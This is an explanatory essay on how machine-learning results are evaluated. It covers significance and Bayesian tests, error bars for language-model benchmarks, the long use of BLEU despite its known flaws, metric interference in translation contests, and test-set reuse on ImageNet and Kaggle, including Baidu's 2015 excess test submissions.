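By 2010 some researchers worried that significance tests had become a formality. Drummond and Japkowicz (2010) describe experimental practice in machine learning as "a habit bordering on ritual". They argue that authors follow fixed rules about which metric, datasets and test to use, and that reviewers don't examine the results closely enough when a paper follows those rules.

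The two disagreed about the solution, so they wrote much of the paper as a debate between positions called "Revision" and "Reform". The case for Revision is that testing protects the field from wasting years on attractive ideas that don't work, and that researchers should learn to choose the right tests. The case for Reform is that a significance test provides remarkably little information even when interpreted correctly, and that requiring one replaces "personal judgment with an ill-understood test". The Reform side also argues that if every publishable claim needs a number, researchers will neglect qualities that are hard to measure, such as whether a person can understand a classifier.

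They agree that people misread the tests. Drummond and Japkowicz quote the psychologist Jacob Cohen's complaint that researchers almost universally take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis (the assumption of no difference) is false. Salzberg's paper on statistical pitfalls contains a similar mistake in a footnote, which defines the p-value as the probability that a result occurred by chance.

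They also question what the usual datasets represent. A significance test supports conclusions about the population the sample came from, and the UCI collection is not a random sample of real-world problems. A correctly applied Wilcoxon test on 14 UCI datasets therefore gives only weak evidence about a hospital's records or a company's email. Salzberg had made the same objection and added that many of the UCI datasets were easy. Revision replies that most of the datasets came from real applications and are varied enough to have some value.

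### How a third algorithm can change the verdict

The Nemenyi test also had a fault that statisticians had known about since the 1960s. It compares average ranks, and an algorithm's rank depends on which other algorithms are included. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show how serious this can be with an invented example. Algorithms A and B run on 20 datasets. B scores 80% and A 50% on the first ten, and the scores are reversed on the other ten. Their overall results are equal, and a test comparing only the two gives a p-value of 1, which is no evidence of a difference.

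If we add three more algorithms, C, D and E, and all three score between A and B on the first ten datasets, A and B are four places apart on those datasets. On the other ten, none of the three scores between A and B, so A and B are one place apart. The average ranks of A and B now differ by 1.5. The critical difference is about 1.4, so A and B are significantly different under the test, although neither algorithm's scores have changed.

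The same thing happens with real algorithms. Benavoli and colleagues ran seven classifiers on 54 UCI datasets and compared two of them, naive Bayes and an extension called hidden naive Bayes, alongside each of the ten possible pairs of the other five. The difference between the two was significant with seven of those pairs but not with the other three. The Wilcoxon test uses only the two algorithms being compared, so its p-value is 0.0002 whichever pair is included.

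Authors could exploit this fault, or benefit from it without knowing. An anonymous reviewer suggested the example of a researcher who compares a new method with an established rival and includes several weaker versions of the new method. When the new method wins, the weaker versions may also beat the rival and push it down several places, but when the rival wins, the new method still comes second. Including the extra versions looks thorough, but it widens the gap in average rank.

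Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of algorithms with the Wilcoxon test, or with a count of wins if the differences are not symmetrically distributed, and correcting for the number of pairs. This change keeps most of Demšar's framework.

### Differences too small to matter

In 2017 Benavoli and Corani went further and, with Marco Zaffalon and Demšar, urged the field to replace significance tests with Bayesian tests. Demšar's earlier paper had done much to spread the significance tests. Williams (2026) agrees and explains the reasoning in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*.

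A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. A difference of a hundredth of a point becomes significant with enough test examples, while even a large one is not significant with too few. A non-significant result could therefore mean that two methods are equally good or that the experiment was too small. In Demšar's Wilcoxon example, the result was clearly significant even though eight of the 14 differences were smaller than 0.01.

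A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true difference between two classifiers, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The researcher also chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter for the purpose at hand, such as one percentage point or less. The posterior then gives the probabilities that classifier A is better by more than this margin, that B is, and that the two are practically equivalent. The researcher accepts a conclusion if its probability exceeds a threshold such as 95%, and otherwise treats the data as insufficient to decide.

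The two language models from the first section disagreed on 81 of 500 questions, with the team's model right on 43 and the rival's on 38. Williams describes a Bayesian version of McNemar's test that estimates the share of disagreements one model would win in the long run. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the team's model is a Beta(44, 39) distribution. The usual region of practical equivalence runs from 45% to 55%, which here means a gap of up to about 1.6 points in total score. The probability is about 57% that the models are practically equivalent, 36% that the team's is better and 7% that the rival's is better. None of these probabilities is near 95%, so we can't decide. The p-value of a significance test leads to the same conclusion, but the Bayesian test also shows how strongly the evidence supports each possibility.

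The analysis depends on how wide the researcher makes the region. Williams notes that a one-point gain matters more for a classifier with 95% accuracy, where it removes a fifth of the errors, than for one with 75%. A researcher could also choose the width after seeing the data to get the desired answer, so fixing it beforehand is safest.

Much of the benefit of Bayesian tests comes from reporting the size of the difference, which does not require Bayesian methods. With the uninformative prior Williams uses for the Bayesian t-test, the 95% interval for the difference is numerically the same as an ordinary confidence interval. A reader can compare either one with the smallest difference that matters in practice. However, the Bayesian version also gives a probability that A is better, which is how people tend to misread p-values.

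### Error bars for language models

Large language models changed which of these tests are practical. Nobody is likely to train a leading model ten times to run a 5×2 test, so most comparisons are between finished models. McNemar's test and the question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends both work this way. Their results apply only to the models as trained, and do not show that one model's training method is better, since a different random seed might have reversed the order.

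A model can also give different answers to the same question. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026) lists random sampling of the output, hardware differences and changes in the test environment among the causes, and criticizes researchers for often treating models as though they always gave the same answer.

Error bars can mislead on small benchmarks. The usual formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, find these formulas acceptable for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small, specialised ones. For example, if a model answers all 15 questions on a test correctly, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, as if we knew the model would never fail. A Bayesian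 calculation with a uniform prior gives a 95% interval from about 79% to just under 100%.

Grouped questions tripled the standard error of the reading test in the first section, and the effect can be larger. Williams analyses classifiers that judge whether a mouse is visible in each second of a video. The test set has 20,343 examples, but they come from only 176 combinations of mouse and video clip, so Williams averages the scores within each combination and treats the averages as 176 observations. Treating every second as independent could have made the standard error up to 11 times too small.

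Practice has lagged far behind this advice. Of five papers that Williams reviewed for a recent leading conference, only one compared its models satisfactorily. That is a tiny sample, but Bean and colleagues also found that only 16% of language-model benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The figures in Demšar's survey were higher, but that survey covered papers comparing algorithms rather than papers introducing benchmarks, so the difference does not prove a decline.

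### Does machine learning need these tests?

Some researchers think the field is right to ignore the advice. In July 2025 the computer scientist Ben Recht discovered that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to complete a 3,800-word checklist. *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) traces how the checklist's statistical requirements grew. The 2021 version had one line on whether authors had reported error bars. The 2023 version added a reference to statistical significance, and the 2024 version added a long paragraph on how to calculate and describe the error bars.

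Recht accepts the original question as reasonable, because some algorithms give wildly different results from one run to the next, but thinks nobody has shown that the longer rules make papers better. The major advances of the past 15 years, such as larger image-recognition networks and the attention mechanism in language models, came from intuition and trial. Regulators have good reason to demand statistical tests before approving a drug, but for a mathematics benchmark with 15 questions, Recht recommends reading the answers. Oddly, the checklist asks authors to disclose their assumptions about normal distributions but does not require them to release their code.

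The computer scientist Jessica Hullman took the other side in her post *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025). She recommends an article by the statistician Weijie Su, who warns of an evaluation crisis like the replication crisis in social science, and wonders why some researchers see requests for error bars as what Recht called "a weird obsession with statistics". In the discussion below the post, Hullman explains that the problem is that authors imply their method is better in general and should replace what came before. If they wrote only that it won in a couple of situations, a rough comparison might do.

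Hullman did not defend the whole checklist, and agreed that significance tests are not the answer and that statistics can make weak work look rigorous. But Hullman asked the critics what they would do instead to restrain exaggerated claims.

In a follow-up post, Recht answered that conferences should insist on open code, data and models. Readers could then try a method themselves and drop it if it didn't work. Recht also argued that sampling error, which error bars measure, is usually less important than systematic error, such as a benchmark that doesn't resemble real use.

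That is often true, but sampling error still matters. Reading 15 answers may show that a model can solve a hard problem, but it won't show whether a one-point lead over another model is real, and many papers rest on such leads. Openness also has a limit, because rerunning the same code on the same data reproduces a lucky result exactly, as Salzberg pointed out in 1997. It helps most when other people try the method on new data.

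Recht's historical argument is hard to settle. Machine learning has made enormous progress without much formal testing, and large improvements are obvious without a p-value. But nobody knows how much time researchers lost on small improvements that were only noise.

The statistician Andrew Gelman thought the two camps were partly arguing about words. *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (Gelman, 2025) observes that language models already work, so they can't strictly need new statistical foundations, though they could benefit from them. Gelman criticized the checklist at least as harshly as Recht did, calling it a "nightmare of bureaucratic red tape", but he objected to judging statistics by it. In his view, a conference committee had given bad statistical advice, and statistics includes more than significance tests and error bars. He would encourage good practices without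 making them compulsory.

By June 2026 the debate had turned to software that reviews papers. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), published on the same blog as Hullman's and Gelman's posts, questions whether anyone can predict what would happen if machine learning suddenly required statistical significance, since the field has progressed through repeated small improvements that others can easily reproduce. It also warns that authors will be able to game any automated rule for deciding which papers deserve attention. For example, a rule that rewarded significant results on Friedman and Nemenyi tests would give authors a reason to add weak versions of their own methods.

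## BLEU: a translation score used long after its faults were known

A statistically significant lead is weak evidence that a system is better if the score measures the wrong thing. Machine translation researchers reported BLEU scores in nearly all their papers for almost twenty years, although critics had shown by 2006 that BLEU could misjudge which system was better.

Word error rate works for speech recognition because a recording has one correct transcript, but a sentence has many correct translations, with different words in a different order, so for a long time only people could judge them. Human judging was expensive and could take weeks, too long for a team that changed its system every day. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced a score that a computer could calculate in seconds by comparing a system's output with one or more human translations, called references.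 In early tests, BLEU ranked a handful of Chinese-to-English translators, human and machine, in much the same order as human judges did. NIST soon used it in the translation evaluations it ran for DARPA.

### How BLEU works

BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. The precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in a reference. The standard version uses sequences of one to four words:

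BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Clipping limits the credit for repetition by counting an n-gram as a match at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Without it, a system could get a near-perfect score by returning only the few words most likely to match. If the output has c words and the reference has r, the penalty is 1 when c > r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

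Suppose the reference is "the minister will visit the port city on Friday morning". One system returns "the minister will visit the harbour on Friday morning", and a faulty one returns "the minister will visit the minister will visit the minister".

| | "Harbour" translation | Repetition, without clipping | Repetition, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8/9 | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| Two-word sequences | 6/8 | 9/9 | 4/9 |
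| Three-word sequences | 4/7 | 6/8 | 3/8 |
| Four-word sequences | 2/6 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.895 | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.39 |

The "harbour" translation has nine words and the reference has ten, so the translation's brevity penalty is e^(1 − 10/9), or 0.895. Without clipping, the repetitive output would score much higher than the "harbour" translation, because every pair of neighbouring words in the repetition also occurs in the reference. But "minister" occurs three times in the repetitive output and only once in the reference, so clipping counts it once, and the output's score falls by half.

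In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the precisions, and they usually multiply the final score by 100. Scores between 20 and 40 are common.

### Early evidence against BLEU

In the example, "harbour" is a reasonable word choice but earns no more credit than "banana" would. Word order also matters little. "On Friday morning harbour the minister will visit the" has the same matches as the sensible version, and therefore the same score.

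*Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) used such shuffles to show how crude the score was. One can cut a translation wherever two neighbouring words don't match a pair in a reference, then rearrange the pieces without losing any matches. A translation with k words and b matching pairs yields k − b pieces, which can be arranged in (k − b)! ways. The sentence about the minister has six arrangements, and an 18-word example in the paper has 40,320.

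No real system shuffles its output like this, so two comparisons of actual systems are stronger evidence. In NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, human judges ranked one entry first, but its BLEU score placed it sixth. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries in the analysis were statistical systems of the same type. BLEU scores explained 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning the seven translations preserved. Without the human-edited entry, they explained 87%.

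The other comparison involved Systran, a translation program based on hand-written rules. Callison-Burch and colleagues trained two statistical systems, a stronger one on the full data and a weaker one on so little data that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each of the three systems. Their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran's quality.

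Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways. They also suggested revisiting ideas that had failed to raise BLEU scores, such as using grammatical information. Padó, Galley and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating MT output with entailment technology* (2008) that BLEU and similar metrics had "increasingly come under suspicion".

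### How outliers inflated the correlation

Supporters of BLEU could still point to its high correlation with human judgement. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has measured such correlations in its metrics task since 2007. People rate the output of competing translation systems, and the organisers rank the metrics by how closely their scores follow the ratings. Other metrics beat BLEU every year, but BLEU's own correlation often looked good enough.

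*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that a few very bad systems were partly responsible for the high correlation between BLEU scores and human scores. If one system is terrible, people and BLEU will both give it a low score. This raises the correlation even if BLEU can't tell the other systems apart.

"Tangled up in BLEU" recalculated the 2019 results after removing systems whose human ratings were far from the median. For English to German, removing two of the 22 systems lowered BLEU's correlation with human ratings from 0.97 to 0.81. For English to Kazakh, it fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares the output with the original text instead of a reference, dropped from 0.92 to about zero on English to German. But on Gujarati to English, removing a poor system that BLEU had overrated raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

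Researchers mostly use BLEU to decide which of two systems is better, so Mathur and colleagues also examined 1,362 pairs of systems. Most published papers reported gains of one or two BLEU points, but human judges confirmed gains of that size only about half the time. Even when the gap was three to five points, the judges found no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. Some of those pairs may have differed by too little for the human evaluation to detect, so these figures probably understate BLEU's reliability somewhat. They still suggest that a typical published gain was weak evidence of a better translation.

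### What researchers did in 769 papers

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, show how little effect the criticism had. They read 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020, each comparing at least two translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% relied on it alone, with no other metric or human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020 that share was 82.1%.

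Over the same decade researchers had proposed at least 108 new metrics. No other paper in the sample used 89% of them.

Significance testing declined too. Its use peaked at 65% of papers in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Most authors treated a large difference in scores as a real one. Marie and colleagues showed why that is unsafe by replacing one sentence of a system's output on a Japanese-to-English test with a single word repeated 10,000 times. The system's score fell by 6.8 points, from 25.5 to 18.7, but a significance test found no significant difference between the two versions, since they were identical everywhere else.

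A significance test on BLEU can also confirm the wrong winner. In the 2020 WMT contest for Japanese-to-English translation, one system had a statistically significant lead of 1.1 BLEU points over another, but human judges ranked the other system first.

Before 2015, researchers rarely copied a rival system's score from an earlier paper instead of running the system themselves. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers did. Many of these comparisons were also between systems trained on different data, so nobody could tell whether the new method or the data had produced the gain. In those two years, 17.4% of papers relied on BLEU alone, ran no significance test, copied scores without using a standard scoring tool, and compared systems trained on different data.

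### Why they kept using it

Researchers kept using BLEU partly because of its cost. It is free and instant, and it works for any language with a reference translation, while a good human evaluation requires paid bilingual judges. But many alternative metrics were just as cheap, and some were easier to use.

Marie and colleagues think researchers kept using BLEU mainly to compare their results with earlier ones. A new paper had to show that it beat older ones, which had reported BLEU, so an author who switched alone would have no earlier scores to compare with. Researchers also felt they knew how much improvement a point of BLEU represented. Some reviewers enforced the habit. One reviewer for a 2017 conference was "rather suspicious" of authors who had reported a rival metric, METEOR, without BLEU.

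BLEU had also served the field well in some ways. The original paper won a leading conference's Test-of-Time award in 2018, and machine translation improved greatly during these years. Organisers of shared evaluations also had human judges check the systems, a step usually missing from individual papers.

### SacreBLEU: one score under one name

The argument that BLEU made results comparable was weaker than it seemed, because researchers calculated BLEU in different ways. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) traced most of the problem to how researchers prepared the reference translations. Before counting matches, a program has to split the text into words and punctuation marks. It may also separate compound words or ignore capitalization. Each choice changes which n-grams can match.

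Post scored the output of one system in several common ways. Its German-to-English score ranged from 31.2 to 33.0, a wider gap than the gains many papers reported. The number of references mattered even more. The same English-to-Finnish output scored 22.0 with one reference and 25.3 with two.

Papers often omitted these details. Post could not determine the exact settings used in several famous papers, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. One popular English-to-German test set existed in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers did not know this. These were mostly honest errors. Post had made one too, when an early version of his software altered the reference and shifted his scores by half a point.

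His remedy was a free program, SacreBLEU, which downloads the reference translations itself so that users can't alter them. It prepares the text in the same way as WMT does, then prints a line that records every setting. Two scores with identical lines are comparable. SacreBLEU was easy to adopt because researchers could keep the metric they knew, but Marie and colleagues found that its use was still far from universal in 2020, and that some researchers compared its scores with scores from other tools. SacreBLEU also makes BLEU more consistent without making it a better measure of translation quality.

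### The move to learned metrics

The best alternatives came from neural networks. COMET, for example, uses a pretrained language model trained further on human ratings of translations. It predicts a rating from the original sentence, the output and the reference. Such a metric can account for "harbour" and "port city" meaning much the same, though its users can't easily see why it gave a particular score.

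*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) tested how well metrics predict which of two systems people will rate higher. The Microsoft researchers used 2.3 million human judgements of sentences from 4,380 systems. COMET matched the human choice in 83.4% of pairs and BLEU in 74.6%. The best metric based on matching text was chrF, which compares short sequences of characters instead of words, at 75.6%. Many of the pairs were nearly equal in quality. Among pairs whose human scores differed significantly, COMET reached 96.5% and BLEU 88.2%.

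They also asked whether using BLEU had hindered the development of Microsoft's systems. Developers there had used it to decide which new models to show to human judges. For pairs of successive Microsoft models, BLEU's rankings matched human judgments 99.4% of the time, slightly more often than COMET's. For comparisons with other companies' systems, which had not been selected using BLEU, its rankings matched only 90.7% of the time, compared with 98.4% for COMET's.

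Developers had probably already discarded models that people would have liked but BLEU scored low, which would explain why BLEU looked almost perfect on the surviving pairs. Kocmi and colleagues call this indirect evidence, since those pairs might also have been easy for any metric to rank. Settling the question would require human judges to rate the rejected models' translations.

They advised researchers to use COMET as the main metric and chrF as a secondary one, and to stop using BLEU. They also recommended significance tests and asked authors to publish their systems' translations. Anyone could then recalculate the scores with a newer metric, so authors would not need to keep using an old one to compare their results with earlier work.

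### Choosing translations with the metric

As metrics improved, researchers began using them to build translation systems as well as to judge them. In one technique, minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system (roughly speaking) produces perhaps 20 candidate translations, a metric scores each against the others, and the system returns the one with the best average score. People generally prefer the results to ordinary output, so the method is legitimate. But if researchers then evaluate the system with the same metric, the score will exaggerate the improvement.

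In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference. When they used COMET to pick English-to-Chinese translations, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4. Normally, a gain of that size would mean that people preferred the new system more than nine times out of ten. But BLEU fell by over four points, and BLEURT, another learned metric, fell slightly. A comparison with human ratings of similar systems confirmed that selecting by COMET inflated the score.

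Judging the system with a different metric often doesn't solve the problem, because learned metrics have similar designs and training data, and so make similar mistakes. At WMT in 2024, Tower-v2 picked its translations with COMET. The organisers' preliminary ranking used two other learned metrics, and Tower-v2 still came first in every language pair. It did not come first in all of them when people judged the output.

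Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on data selected with different metrics. Each model scored best on the metric used to select its data, but models trained on selected data also scored higher on most metrics than a model trained on a random sample.

They also tried to correct the inflated scores with a method called MintAdjust. It uses systems that were not selected with COMET to learn how COMET scores normally relate to those of other metrics, then predicts the score COMET would have given the affected system without interference. This raised COMET's agreement with human rankings from 0.678 to 0.685, on a scale from 0 to 1, for comparisons with the strongest rivals. It made practically no difference over all comparisons, so researchers still can't remove the bias reliably.

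In August 2025, WMT's organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic scores might favour systems that use metrics to choose among translations. The final results supported the warning. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on the automatic scores in all but one language pair, but did considerably worse than the leaders with human judges. It was still the best of the smaller, open systems, so the metrics had overrated a good system.

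The ranking that went wrong combined five scores, including ratings from two large language models. Some participants had used the language-model rating method to train their systems. This is an example of Goodhart's law, though they broke no rules. In 2006 Callison-Burch and colleagues had themselves listed tuning a system to raise BLEU among the metric's acceptable uses, at least until someone found a better one.

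### What the field uses now

WMT no longer uses BLEU for its main rankings. In 2025 it used learned metrics and language-model judges to choose which systems people would evaluate, usually 18 for each language pair. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers instead used chrF++, a relative of chrF, calculated with SacreBLEU, because nobody had shown that the learned metrics were reliable for those languages.

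The official results came from human annotators, who in most languages marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues think marking the errors first makes the final score more reliable. Because human annotation is expensive, they had used metrics to reduce the number of systems. But a system that the metrics underrated might never be evaluated by people, much like the models that Microsoft's developers had rejected because of BLEU.

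WMT dropped this filter for the October 2026 conference. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate every system, though the rules allow the organisers to leave out only obviously bad outliers (WMT, 2026). To make this affordable, the organisers planned to vary how many translations people judge from each system.

The metrics task continues because researchers still need quick scores between human evaluations. WMT (2026) provides references for only some languages. Many of those references are machine translations that people have corrected, so a metric that rewards similarity to the reference, as BLEU does, could favour systems that resemble the one that produced it.

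## ImageNet: what happens when everyone reuses one test set

WMT's organisers prepare new texts for each contest, so nobody can tune a translation system to them beforehand. Computer vision researchers, by contrast, spent most of the 2010s comparing image classifiers on the same photographs. Statistical theory gave them good reason to fear that this reuse would make the scores worthless. When some of them later collected new photographs, accuracy fell sharply, but the ranking of the classifiers barely changed.

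### How ImageNet became the measure of progress

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs from the web, which a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li presented in 2009. An annual contest based on it began in 2010. The best-known task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as container ships and Welsh springer spaniels. Teams trained their systems on about 1.2 million images and checked their progress on a labelled validation set of 50,000. The organisers kept the labels for a separate test set of 100,000 images on their own server.

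A system could name five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as an error if the correct category was not among them. In 2012 AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network from the University of Toronto, had an error rate of about 15%, while the runner-up's was 26%. Within two years nearly all the leading entries were neural networks, and accuracy on ImageNet had become the usual evidence of progress in computer vision.

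The textbook rule is that researchers should use a test set only once, after tuning their models. But most ImageNet papers reported accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, which researchers had also used to develop the models. Nobody limited how often they could use these images.

### Why reuse should cause trouble

Reuse does little harm if researchers choose all their models before seeing any scores. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of a score being wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n), where n is the number of test items. For k models, the probability that at least one score is wrong by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

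ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

All k scores then lie within ε of the models' true accuracies with probability at least 1 − δ. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and δ = 0.05, the margins are:

| Models tested | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.32 |

The number of models hardly matters because it appears only inside a logarithm. Going from a thousand models to a million adds 0.3 points.

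In practice, researchers use each score to decide what to try next, so each new model depends partly on the test data. Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies to the new model's score, and the error in that score can be much larger. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose a contest has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and a participant submits 1,000 lists of random answers. By luck, about half of the lists score slightly above 50%. The participant keeps those and submits one more list, made up of their majority answer for each item.

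Each list the participant kept agrees with the hidden labels a little more often than chance, and a majority vote combines these small advantages. The final list would score about 61% on the test set but only 50% on new data. For 1,000 models chosen in advance, the formula gives an error of at most 3.6 points. Under this attack the error grows roughly with √(k/n), so extra submissions keep raising the score.

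### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's solution is to reveal less. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, works like this:

1. The organisers choose a margin, such as one percentage point.
2. A participant submits a model, and the server calculates its score privately.
3. If the score beats the participant's previous best by more than the margin, the server rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publishes it.
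4. Otherwise the server shows the previous best again.

With a margin of one point, a participant can see a new score only about a hundred times, however many models they submit. In the random-answer attack, most submissions would reveal almost nothing. Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows only slowly with the number of submissions, even if participants choose every model in response to earlier scores. But the worst-case guarantee is loose. For 1,000 models and 50,000 test images, it allows an error of roughly ten percentage points, far more than the gaps between leading classifiers.

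In simulations, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt also tested a version that sets its own margin, using 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant, so an ordinary contest would lose little by using the Ladder.

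One participant with many accounts could still get around the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the organisers would need about 30 times as many against someone with 30 accounts.

### Baidu's 30 accounts

In May 2015 the Chinese search company Baidu reported an ImageNet error rate of 4.58%. That February, Google's best result had been 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%, according to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015).

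The test server's rules allowed two submissions a week. Three days after Baidu's announcement, the organisers noticed irregularities. ImageNet (2015) reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in less than six months, including more than 40 over five days in March. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with others' and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months, which news reports called a ban.

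The organisers said the extra submissions mattered because a team could pick the best of many similar models by their test scores and could use the test data to decide which methods to develop further. If 200 equally good models had independent chance errors on 100,000 images, picking the best would gain a team about 0.18 points over the average. Baidu led Google by 0.22 points. Similar models share many errors, so the real gain was probably smaller. It could still decide a contest this close, but it could not explain Baidu's improvement from its earlier error rate of 5.98%. Developers on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, later gained in the same way by privately testing many variants.

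Baidu first apologised for a "mistake" in a message signed by the team's leader, Ren Wu. After an internal inquiry, the company said a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and that it had dismissed the person responsible. It also introduced staff training and a scientific advisory board.

Wu denied cheating. In an email to AIwire, Wu argued that the limit applied to each person, so the paper's five authors could have made about 260 submissions. Wu admitted that the team had exceeded even this limit in two of the weeks. The argument does not explain why five people used 30 accounts.

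Commentators disagreed about how serious it was. *MIT Technology Review* called it machine learning's "first cheating scandal", while The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* pointed out that everyone had some access to the test scores and Baidu had simply taken more than its share. The organisers enforced their rule within about a week of noticing the problem. Other researchers could still test models on the public validation set as often as they wanted.

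### New photographs for an old test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues examined the effects of years of test-set reuse. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

For ImageNet, the researchers built a new version of the validation set, since most papers had used it. They collected photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They showed online workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select those that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each image. The grids included some of the original images, so the researchers could measure how often workers selected them and choose new images with similar selection rates. The new set had 10,000 images.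 For CIFAR-10, two graduate students labelled the images, and the new set had 2,000 images.

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. These are some of the ImageNet results, counting only a system's first guess:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
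| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain such a drop, because the 95% confidence intervals extend only about one point to either side. The remaining explanations are overfitting to the old images or a systematic difference between the old and new images.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new tests than older models did. If overfitting were the main cause of the drop, they should have lost the most, since they came from the longest history of tuning on the same images. The improvements made over those years were real and carried over to the new tests. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a ten-point gain on the old test became an 11-point gain on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a ten-point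 gain became one of nearly 17 points.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder for the models. To see how much image selection mattered, they made two more test sets from the same Flickr photographs. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they used only the images that workers had selected most often, but 11.8 points lower on the main new set. Every image in both sets had a correct label, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks developed after AlexNet.

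The explanation is incomplete. Workers had selected the images in the main new set at least as often as the originals, so by that measure the new images should not have been harder. Recht and colleagues also couldn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same number of points, leaving the ranking unchanged.

They suggest two reasons why the ranking survived. Researchers may have followed something like the Ladder without knowing it, by paying attention only to clear improvements on the best previous score. Blum and Hardt had also raised this possibility. The other reason is that the models resembled one another. The theory allows participants to submit any list of answers they like, but researchers submitted neural networks trained in similar ways on the same data. Such networks make many of the same errors, so one is less likely to outscore another by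 luck. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

### The same check on Kaggle

Kaggle is a cleaner test because nobody has to recreate an old dataset. Each contest's test set has a public and a private part, usually divided at random. Contestants see their public scores as they work, while the private scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. If contestants overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

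Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. They looked most closely at 34 contests that used plain accuracy. In most of these, the average gap between the two scores was under two percentage points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Even a contest with 35,247 submissions showed no large effect.

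Five contests had larger gaps, but each had a faulty or very small test set. In one, the public and private parts were not split properly at random. Three had parts with only 90 to 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

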